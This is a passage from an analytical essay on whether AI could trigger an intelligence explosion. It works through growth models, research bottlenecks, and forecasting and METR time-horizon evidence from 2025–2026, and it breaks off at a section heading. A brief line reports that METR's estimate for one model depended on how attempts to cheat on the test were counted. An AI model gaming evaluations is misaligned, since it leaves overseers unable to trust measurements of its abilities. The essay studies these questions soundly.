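At 10% per generation, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations. That is about half a century at one generation a year, or just over twelve years at four a year.

If the gains instead shrink, to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, G never exceeds about 1.21 times its starting value, and strict tracking fails at the first comparison. Suppose our G is 100 and AI1's is 110, or 10% more. The best system we can build has a G of 110, and the best system AI1 can build has a G of 115.5, which is only 5% more. In this example, machines surpass people in the first generation, but there is no explosion.

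Yampolskiy answers worries of this kind by noting that diminishing returns can add up without limit. The terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on keep shrinking, yet their sum is infinite. He is right about the mathematics, but growth without limit can still be too slow to count as an explosion. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), G grows without limit, but a hundredfold rise takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, or roughly two trillion years at one generation per second.

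The argument therefore depends heavily on proportionality, for which Chalmers has only suggestive evidence. He observes that the difference between Alan Turing and an average human was enough for one to design a computer and the other nothing of importance. But Turing also had training and colleagues that the average person lacked, and one case among people can't establish a ratio that holds over dozens of generations of machines. Chalmers knows that this is the weak point. In his 2012 reply, he thought the success of his arguments might largely depend on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

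He also loosened the conditions so that strict tracking has to hold only within one class of systems, such as those with a particular architecture, and only for as many generations as the result requires. It is also enough for G to correlate with the ability to build systems that have H, even if G does not correlate with H itself. For example, good designers may not be especially happy but may be good at designing happy systems.

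### Where people enter the argument

This version refers to humans twice. G has to be self-amplifying relative to us, which makes us the starting point, and Chalmers describes the final systems as far above human levels. But the proof works for any starting system that can build something with more G than it has, as long as proportionality holds from there, even if the starting system is less capable than a person.

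Chalmers makes the same point about his original argument. A system far less intelligent than us overall could start the sequence if it could improve itself or design better successors. He considers people the clearest example of a system with this ability and doesn't find it obvious that anything less intelligent has it. His theoretical example is the Gödel machine, AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-improving program. In 2012 Schmidhuber thought these machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion, while Chalmers noted that their implementation lagged far behind the theory.

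The G version gives human level no special role, which answers Walsh's question about why that level should be special. His doubt about whether we can start the process remains, now as a doubt about whether G is self-amplifying relative to us.

### An individual or a community

"Let AI0 be us" leaves open whether "us" means a person or a research community, and the induction works differently for each.

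Suppose the best individual programmer has a G of 10 and, working alone, could build a system with a G of 3. The research community has a combined G of 1,000 and builds a machine with a G of 12, which is now a better programmer than anyone alive.

If AI0 is the best individual, the machine has 1.2 times AI0's G. Proportionality then guarantees only that the machine can build a system with a G of 3.6, far below its own 12. If AI0 is the community, the machine falls short of AI0 by 988 points, so the induction has not begun. The sequence seems to start only if we take G from the individual and G′ from the community. People at level 10 have then built a machine at level 12, which should be able to build one at 14.4, but this ignores that the individual at level 10 didn't build the first machine.

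Good's argument has the same difficulty, because "any man however clever" is an individual, and no individual designs a modern AI system. Yudkowsky avoids part of the problem in a footnote by choosing the word "agency" over "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. The AI researcher Eric Drexler went further in a private communication that Everitt and colleagues report, arguing that a research process in which AI tools do more and more of the work could itself become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent. On that view, the whole process should be compared with the human research community, and no single machine in it has to surpass any human.

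The community could run many copies of its machine. In the example, 84 copies would have a combined G of 1,008 if their abilities added up perfectly. If the combined G grew only with the square root of the number of copies, reaching about 1,000 would take about 6,900 copies.

There may even be a limit that no number of copies can pass. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks. Two teams that write the same paper have produced one paper's worth of ideas. Some steps also have to wait for others, as when a training run depends on the results of the previous one. Copies of one model tend to share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein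 and a Bohr.

Copies also have advantages, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. With enough computing power, a machine that beats every individual may soon become a group that beats the community. But that depends on how well the copies coordinate, which beating every individual doesn't establish.

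### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff, whose 1985 article is the source of the speed explosion, kept the individual and the community apart from the start. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, lists seven milestones:

| Milestone | Content |
|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer study group of 1956, where modern AI began |
| B | A general theory of problem solving |
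| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns |
| E | A machine with about one person's problem-solving ability in its fields |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the computer science community |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity |

Solomonoff called useful self-improvement a "critical point" and placed it before parity with one person. He expected parity a few years after machines could usefully improve themselves and learn from English text. He allowed about ten more years to match the whole computer science community by building ten thousand duplicates of the first machine to reach parity.

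His equations begin at the community level. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together and starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, R the rate of spending on machine researchers, and A a constant (unrelated to milestone A):

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Money buys machine researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more of them. Solomonoff assumed that a research community of constant size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years, and that a community of size 2 would double it every two years. If spending could initially add a tenth of a community per year, the community's size would become infinite after about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take about 21.5 years, and with ten times the spending about 4.6. Solomonoff thought the infinity meant that his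 equations break down, but he considered a hundredfold increase within the 11 years very likely, which would reach milestone G.

These equations contain no threshold at the human level. They use human ability as a unit of measurement, where c = 1 is one human community's worth of research. The model does assume that computing power can produce the kind of research people do, which Solomonoff thought would become possible at milestone E.

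In an afterthought, Solomonoff guessed that he had overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the community by a factor of at least three to ten. He had no measurements to support this, but he thought two experts' knowledge would be more useful in one mind than split between two people. Scientists who talk to each other exchange only a little of what they know, while the parts of one large machine could share everything. If so, one machine with a thousand times a person's capacity would do far more research than a thousand people. Trammell's constraints concern how well many researchers can work at once, so Trammell could be right about adding more minds and Solomonoff could still be right about building a bigger one.

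### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the *crossover* as the point when most of the inputs to a system's further improvement come from the system itself rather than from people. He placed it between the human baseline and the level at which one system matches all of humanity, but the definition doesn't mention either level.

Suppose people contribute 60 units of improvement a month and the AI contributes 40. If the AI's contribution doubles to 80, the crossover has happened, whether the AI is one brilliant machine or a million mediocre ones. The crossover can also happen without any progress in AI. If half the researchers resign and the human contribution falls to 30, the AI's 40 units become the majority. An AI could also surpass every individual researcher without reaching the crossover, because a large human community may still contribute more in total.

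The crossover is therefore a better sign than human parity of who is driving progress, but by itself it is a poor sign of an explosion. After the resignations, total improvement drops from 100 units to 70. The shares can also be hard to define. If a researcher has an idea that an AI could not have had, and only the AI could test it, neither would have achieved anything alone. Each is then responsible for the whole improvement on one way of counting and half of it on another.

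### The efficiency-growth model

Recent economic models drop the comparison of minds and count labour. Ord describes the common structure, which Davidson and colleagues use in their work on automated AI research. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology.
- L is the amount of research labour.
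- δ is the productivity of each researcher (not Chalmers's ratio).
- λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. When it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work.
- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this equation is slower than exponential. For AI, modellers let A stand for computational efficiency, so that a stock of computing power C supplies research labour of

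L = CA

If AI systems become twice as efficient, the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when r is above 1, which means λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the effect of research labour by 2^λ and the difficulty of finding ideas by 2^β, so growth accelerates if the first factor is larger.

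For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, efficiency in the model becomes infinite in a little under eight years. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and growth slows.

The human benchmark comes from the starting assumption that AI can do research as well as a human, which lets modellers put AI labour into an equation that economists designed for human researchers. But AI doesn't have to match humans exactly for growth to accelerate. If each AI researcher does every task at half a person's speed, so that L = CA/2, the equation gains a constant factor and the exponent on A stays the same. With λ at 0.6, progress at any given level of efficiency is about a third slower, and each doubling takes about 50% longer. Whether growth accelerates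 still depends only on whether λ exceeds β.

But if an AI can't do some essential part of research at all, L = CA overstates the labour that AI supplies, and the outcome depends on how people and machines share the work. The model therefore requires AI that can do every essential part of research, and human parity is one convenient way to specify this.

Trammell objects to the equation's constant λ, which means that every doubling of research labour speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. With enough labour, technology could then advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible, since no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. In Trammell's own model, research is limited by whichever is scarcer, labour or the "parallelization technology" for dividing up and combining the work.

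If that technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than labour but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. In this model, past data on λ and β can rule out an explosion but can't establish that one will occur. The missing quantity describes how well very large numbers of AI researchers can work together, which comparing one AI with one person doesn't measure.

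Computing power may not stay constant either. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The title takes the automation of research as the starting point and doesn't mention a human level of intelligence.

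Because the model describes an explosion of labour, it is less informative about where the process ends. After a thousandfold rise in A, each AI researcher may be no more intelligent than at the start, so there could be an enormous change without any machine that counts as AI+. Yet Chalmers wrote in 2012 that a being able to do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be many levels beyond us, "if not human:mouse, then at least human:dog" in substance. That fits awkwardly with his earlier stipulation that extra speed alone is not extra intelligence. Whether the model's outcome is far beyond human level depends on whether the comparison is with one researcher or the whole community, and on whether speed counts.

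### Trigger or yardstick

We can separate the two uses by imagining that another species had built the first machines. Arguments that rely on the designers' ability would still work, with that species in our place. Only the uses that measure the outcome against people would lose their meaning.

| Version | Is the human benchmark needed as a trigger? | Is it needed as a yardstick? |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No. Beating people at everything is sufficient, but beating the designers at design would do | Yes, to say that human intelligence is "left far behind" |
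| Chalmers's three grades | Only because people are the first designers | Yes, in the definitions of AI+ and AI++ |
| Chalmers's G and H | No. Any system with a self-amplifying capacity can start the sequence | Yes, to call the result far above human levels |
| Solomonoff's milestones | No for self-improvement, which comes before parity. The growth model needs machines that can do human research | Yes, because the human community is the unit |
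| Bostrom's crossover | No. It depends on who contributes most of the improvement | No |
| The efficiency-growth model | Not exact parity, but AI has to be able to do all the research | Only to describe the outcome in human terms |

The human benchmark that matters for triggering an intelligence explosion is the ability of AI designers working together with the tools they have at the time. A forecaster's claim that machines have reached human level is relevant to the start of an explosion only if it compares the machines with those designers, or if there is separate evidence that the machines can do the designers' work.

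## Whether an explosion needs a closing gap

In the popular argument, the shrinking gap between machines and people is a reason to expect an explosion. A closing gap might be *necessary* for an explosion, *sufficient* to produce one, or *evidence* that one is coming. Clouds are necessary for rain but not sufficient, and they are fairly good evidence of it.

In one sense, an intelligence explosion trivially needs a closing gap, because machines that start below human level must pass it to get far beyond it. But the gap could stay wide for years and close only during the explosion, and Chalmers allowed that a system far less intelligent than people might start the explosion. The requirement would help forecasters only if machines had to close some particular gap before an explosion could begin.

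### A gap that closes at the last moment

Suppose a machine's ability, A, grows according to

dA/dt = 0.1A²

with time in years, A starting at 1 and the human level at 1,000. The solution is A = 10/(10 − t), which becomes infinite in year 10. The table compares this machine with one that simply doubles its ability every year.

| Year | Accelerating machine | Machine that doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
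| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 955 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 1,017 |

In year 9, a year before the end, the accelerating machine still has about 99% of its gap left, and it later closes the second half of the gap in less than four days. The doubling machine has closed half its gap by year 9, so a forecaster who watched only the gap would worry about the wrong machine. A year later, the doubling machine is at 1,024 and the accelerating one is beyond any level the scale can measure. Measuring the gap as a ratio doesn't help, because in year 9 the accelerating machine is at a hundredth of the human level and the doubling machine is at about half.

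The crossing comes late even without the infinity, which Ord rules out if each system needs some minimum time to build its successor. If the accelerating machine improves every three months by a quarter of its yearly rate, it passes 1,000 at year 11.5. A year earlier it is at 33, with about 97% of the gap remaining.

A better early sign in this example is the time each doubling takes. The accelerating machine takes five years for its first doubling, two and a half years for its second and 15 months for its third. An observer could notice that the doublings are getting faster without knowing the human level. Ord counts such measurements as limited evidence of an explosion, and also recommends tracking the generation time, the time from one system to its successor.

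The gap can also close without any explosion, because people may be making all the improvements. Chess programs overtook the best human players and then kept gaining at nearly the same rate as before. A closing gap shows that AI researchers are making progress, which is some evidence that they can eventually build machines able to do research. But a closing gap is poor evidence about whether or when an explosion would start.

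### Parity without an explosion

AI can close the gap with human researchers without setting off an intelligence explosion. Suppose a laboratory's AI systems match its researchers at every research task and take over all the research. Each time they double the efficiency of AI, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes three times as much work. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 18 months and the third 27 months. After four doublings and about eight years, AI is 16 times as efficient as it was at parity, and progress is still slowing down. Automation has helped a lot, since an unchanged human staff would have needed three years for the second doubling and nine for the third.

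In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) criticize Good's "unquestionably" for this reason. They define automatable AI research as research in which AI can make improvements at least as large as human researchers can at the same cost. They separately define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power.

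In their baseline model, acceleration depends on how strongly better algorithms speed up the search for further improvements. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly speeds up the search by 0.4%. It also makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up the search by 0.8%. The total speedup is 0.4% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 0.8%. Progress accelerates only if this total is above 1%, so here it slows, whether or not the AI has reached parity.

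Even if the total exceeds 1%, it may not stay above it. AI systems that match every researcher still need computing power for experiments and data for training, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of either could weaken the feedback. AI could also get much better at AI research without improving much at other work. The gap in research ability would then close and progress in algorithms might accelerate, while AI remained worse than people at other work. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for recent AI, each unit of capability adds about 9% to research productivity, below the 15% needed for acceleration, though they think the return has been rising.

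Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the best reason to think that parity would be nearly sufficient for an explosion. They calculate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. They also cite historical estimates in which the returns to research outweigh diminishing returns. If those returns persisted and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Parity would therefore probably bring a large jump in research labour, but whether the jump would keep compounding depends on the returns, which they describe as very uncertain.

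### The tasks that still need people

The gap matters most because AI research consists of many tasks, and the slowest ones hold up the rest. Suppose that a project takes 100 days and that machines take over 90 days' worth of the work, which they do 100 times faster. Their part now takes 0.9 days, but people still need ten days for the remainder. The project takes 10.9 days, so it is about nine times faster instead of 100. In general:

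speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that machines do, and s is how many times faster than people they do it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces this kind of limit to Gene Amdahl, who showed in 1967 that the part of a computation that has to run in sequence limits how much adding processors can speed it up.

| Share of the work that machines do | Speed-up with machines 100 times faster | Speed-up with machines 1,000 times faster |
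|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

While people still do a tenth of the work, making already very fast machines ten times faster adds little to the overall speed. If people do even 1% of the work, machines can speed up the whole by at most a factor of 100. By this formula, progress can accelerate without limit only if the share of work that needs people keeps falling towards zero. The relevant measure of the gap is therefore the share of research tasks that still need people, not a machine's average score.

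The economist Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that in the United States, capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. They find that the gains from automation come mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. This fits the formula, in which progress depends on both how many tasks move to machines and how good the machines are.

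A limited speed-up could still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, with no change in the underlying curve. The formula gives close to a tenfold speed-up when machines do 90% of the work.

### Reorganising the work

The formula assumes that the project stays the same, but a laboratory with very fast machines would probably organise its research differently. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl, in which he proposed enlarging the problem instead of finishing the same one sooner. Suppose a researcher spends five hours choosing experiments and five hours running them. With machines that run experiments 100 times faster, the researcher could keep the ten-hour day and run experiments that would previously have taken 500 hours. The extra experiments are probably less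 useful than the first few, so knowledge would grow less than the number of experiments.

Machines can also replace a human task with a different one. If people are better than machines at guessing which of ten ideas will work, a laboratory could test all ten instead of guessing. How far this can go is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that standard growth models treat researchers as interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he models research as a set of distinct tasks, some of which only people can do.

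In this model, extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage of work on another. A number σ between 0 and 1 measures how easily it can do so. With an unlimited supply of AI labour, the highest possible speed-up is

1/h^(1/(1 − σ))

where h is the share of tasks that only people can do. At σ = 0, tasks can't substitute for each other at all, and the limit with h at 10% is 10, as in Amdahl's formula with infinitely fast machines. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, taken from an earlier model of AI automation, and it raises the limit to about 370. A modest amount of substitution therefore makes a great difference, though the estimate is uncertain, and Tadepalli's range runs from 0 to 0.83.

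The model also gives the most precise answer to whether a closing gap is necessary. It assumes that h shrinks as technology advances but never reaches zero, so machines never become able to do everything. An explosion is possible anyway if two conditions hold:

λμ > (1 − σ)β and λη > β

As in the efficiency-growth model, λ measures how well researchers work in parallel and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new quantities are μ, how quickly h shrinks as technology advances, and η, how quickly the AI labour supplied by a given amount of computing power grows. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, an explosion requires the human-only share to fall with every doubling of technology by more than about 21% when σ is 0.5, or more than about 37% when σ is 0. The gap must therefore keep closing fast enough, but it never has to close completely.

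This result depends on h shrinking at a constant proportional rate forever. If 1% of tasks always needed people, research capacity would eventually reach a limit. With σ at 0.61, that limit would be more than 100,000 times the original capacity, so progress could still accelerate dramatically before reaching it.

The condition on η is another reason to think that a closing gap is not sufficient for an explosion. If machines learn new tasks but don't become more efficient, the laboratory spreads the same computing power over more tasks and gains no more AI labour. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, the human-only share shrank fast enough, but efficiency improved too slowly for an explosion. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come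 from past AI development. Chan and colleagues also think that hard-to-automate tasks don't necessarily prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, but they note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard.

### Vinding's two models

Some writers think counting the human abilities machines have surpassed is the wrong way to track progress. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding observes that people have always used their latest tools to build the next ones, so machines that build machines would be less of a break with the past than they seem. If human programmers stopped being the main limit, hardware production and energy would soon become the main limits instead.

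Vinding expresses the disagreement as two simple models. In the first, individual cognitive ability is by far the main limit on technological and economic progress. The relevant measure is the share of human abilities that machines have surpassed, and once machines surpass enough of them, the economy starts to double in months or weeks. In the second, cognitive ability is one of many limits, along with materials, energy and instruments. The relevant measure is how much all tools together contribute to what people can achieve. That contribution has increased for centuries, and the model predicts that economic growth will follow existing trends even after machines surpass people at every cognitive task.

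Vinding prefers the second model, mostly on historical grounds. Human brains have changed little in 20,000 years, so most growth since then must have come from culture and tools. Computers have been far better than people at calculation for decades, yet world economic growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. The economy doubled roughly three times over that period, and Vinding finds no earlier stretch of three doublings in which growth slowed. Many technologies also have little room left to improve. Electric motors, pumps and power lines, for example, are already around 90% efficient.

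Critics reply that population growth also slowed after the 1960s, which weakened the old feedback between more people and more ideas. Vinding accepts that this mattered but adds that innovation per person has fallen too. The critics also say that progress comes mainly from new technologies, so it matters little that motors are almost perfectly efficient. Other machines are far from their limits. For example, when it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a heat pump could in principle deliver about 30 times as much heat as the energy it uses, but current ones deliver about four times as much.

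The evidence from computers is weaker than it looks, because the partial-automation formula also predicts little acceleration while machines do only some of the work. Even if superhuman calculation had done half of all research since 1950, it would have at most doubled the speed of research. The historical record therefore fits both the view that cognitive ability is one limit among many and the view that the remaining human tasks are the main limit.

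Vinding also expected rising costs and scarce data to slow AI down within a few years, but they haven't. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems could complete only seconds-long AI research tasks in 2023, but by 2026 could complete tasks that take experts hours or days. The second model is more convincing about the wider economy, where factories and power stations take years to build, than about software. An explosion in AI software could be well under way before those limits slowed it.

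### People and machines as one team

A related objection is that nobody has designed computers unaided for decades, so machines should not be compared with unaided people. The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, argues that superhuman intelligences already exist as groups of people working together through computers. His example is the chip company Intel, whose engineers and computers designed faster chips. Those chips ran better design software, which took over more of the engineers' work. Intel was improving itself in a direct feedback loop, yet its growth slowed as it got bigger.

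On this view, the human part of the partnership shrinks gradually as the machine part grows, so there is no moment when computers catch up with people and suddenly take off. The objection is right about the comparison, since the relevant benchmark for the trigger is already a team of designers with their tools. But a gradual handover doesn't guarantee gradual acceleration. Suppose machines that are 100 times faster than people take over another tenth of the research each year. Research is about twice as fast after five years, five times after eight and nine times after nine. When the machines take over the last tenth in the tenth year, research becomes 100 times as fast.

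Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better chips have long helped engineers design better chips. They suggest that AI may be different because it replaces people in a growing share of research, so each advance in software speeds up more of the process. When people are still essential to much of the work, as Intel's engineers were, the formula predicts modest gains. But machines probably wouldn't take over the last tenth of the research as easily as the first, because people are likely to keep the tasks that are hardest to automate. If the last tenth took decades, the partnership between people and machines would look much as Naam describes.

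### Waiting for experiments

Even a machine that needed no human help would have to wait for the results of its experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a more intelligent researcher chooses better hypotheses to test but can't make each test go faster. Luuk simulated agents that had to find useful discoveries among many useless hypotheses. Intelligence, β, was the probability that an agent picked the best available hypothesis instead of picking at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

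β + (1 − β)r

When useful hypotheses are very rare, r is close to zero and the chance is close to β. An agent that always chooses best (β = 1) is then about ten times faster than one with β = 0.1, and it can never be more than ten times faster. The simulated agents took the following average times to make all the discoveries they could:

| Agent | Each test takes 1 unit of time | Each test takes 100 units |
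|---|---|---|
| Almost random (β = 0.0009) | 814 | 80,626 |
| Ordinary (β = 0.1) | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Perfect chooser (β = 1) | 9.4 | 902 |

The perfect chooser took longer with slow tests than the almost random agent took with fast ones. The slow tests represent physical experiments and the fast ones digital experiments, though the simulated physical problems were also more complicated in other ways. Luuk concludes that a superintelligent system's competence in the physical world would grow in a "slow explosion", with major breakthroughs taking months to years.

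The limit on the advantage of intelligence partly follows from how Luuk defines it. The definition uses a probability, which can't exceed 1, so the model can't represent an agent that thinks of better hypotheses than the ones it is given. The model also doesn't allow a more intelligent agent to invent a quicker test. Luuk admits that better instruments could make later tests much faster, but replies that the instruments would need testing too. Running many experiments at once would also help, except where each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

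Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where tests can run at the speed of computers. This includes much of AI research, so the experimental bottleneck is a stronger argument against sudden advances in medicine or manufacturing than against an explosion in software. But AI developers still have to wait for training runs. Chan and colleagues report that these can take three months or more, although developers can shorten them with more efficient methods or keep improving a model they have already trained. If a tenth of a project's time went to training runs that nobody could shorten, replacing every person on the project with AI would make it at most ten times faster.

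## What tests in 2025 and 2026 show about the gap

In some tests of AI, people compete against the machines. In others, they judge the machines' work or supply the unit of measurement. Some measures have no human comparison. Whether a score can reveal a gap between AI and people, and which people the gap is with, depends on these differences.

### Forecasters against bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs one of the most direct contests. Professional forecasters and AI bots assign probabilities to the same events in the coming months, such as whether OpenAI will file to sell shares to the public by a given date. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and does the same for ten bots, which it picks by their results on other questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score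 is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score about −15. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bots by an average of 20 points per question. Under the yes-or-no formula, this means they typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. By summer 2026, the lead had fallen to 0.26 points, or about 0.3% more probability (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

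The gap fluctuated. The professionals led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, then by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 in the next three contests, and then by only 1.25 in spring 2026. In mid-2025, anyone extending the trend would have predicted a wider gap. Much of the early movement may have been noise, because each contest has few questions (99 in spring 2026). Metaculus notes that the bots' true level could have stayed the same throughout the first four contests.

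The summer result is compatible with equal skill, but also with a modest lead for either side. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a lead of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of that season's questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

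The answer also depends on whether the comparison is with a team or an individual. In summer, four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, down from nine in spring. Combining bots' forecasts helps up to a point, but adding weaker bots made the combined forecast worse, and with all 274 bots included it trailed the professionals by 12 points.

A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from them. On prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about unusual events, the best system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024,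 so it compares the AI systems of 2026 with an extrapolation of the superforecasters' earlier performance.

Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that a new round of human forecasts would fix this flaw only until those forecasts also went out of date. The firm had not found language models equal to superforecasters in its own client work, though it admitted that the sample was small. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint about old forecasts is fair. It also cited Metaculus's reports that professionals led "by a large margin", but this was no longer true in spring or summer 2026.

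Forecasting tests also cover only some of the questions people want answered. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional forecasting questions, but asks how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions. An example is how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments and companies need answers to such questions when they choose between policies, and a contest about single events doesn't test whether AI can provide them.

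### Human working time as a unit

METR's time horizon compares machines with people indirectly. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve for the chance of success, which in its simplest form is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here, t is the time a task takes people, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A system with h = 2 hours and b = 1 succeeds at half of two-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the machine works on them. AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

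The newest results come from METR's November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that this task length, called the horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold per year. If that continued, the horizon would reach a working year about 20 months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

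METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI models with professionals who have about five years' relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But these professionals come to each task without the background knowledge an employee would have. A programmer who already knows a project might finish a "one-week" task much sooner, so completing such a task isn't the same as replacing a week of that programmer's work.

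Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and the November update added much longer ones.

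The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the recorded times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. Stronger professionals may also have taken on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might change the doubling time too.

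Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always raise its difficulty for machines by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Increasing a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time can therefore stay steady even when the underlying ability starts to improve faster or slower.

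The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Even within software, METR (2026) found in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the estimate changed a great deal depending on how it detected and counted attempts to cheat on the test.

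A time horizon has no built-in point of parity. People fail some long tasks as well, so they have a 50% horizon of their own, and a comparison would require measuring it on the same tasks. Without that, a horizon of one week shows that a machine can do work that takes people a long time, but not how far it is from a human level. (As Ord observed, even an infinite horizon could leave a machine without some abilities that people have.)

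### An index without people

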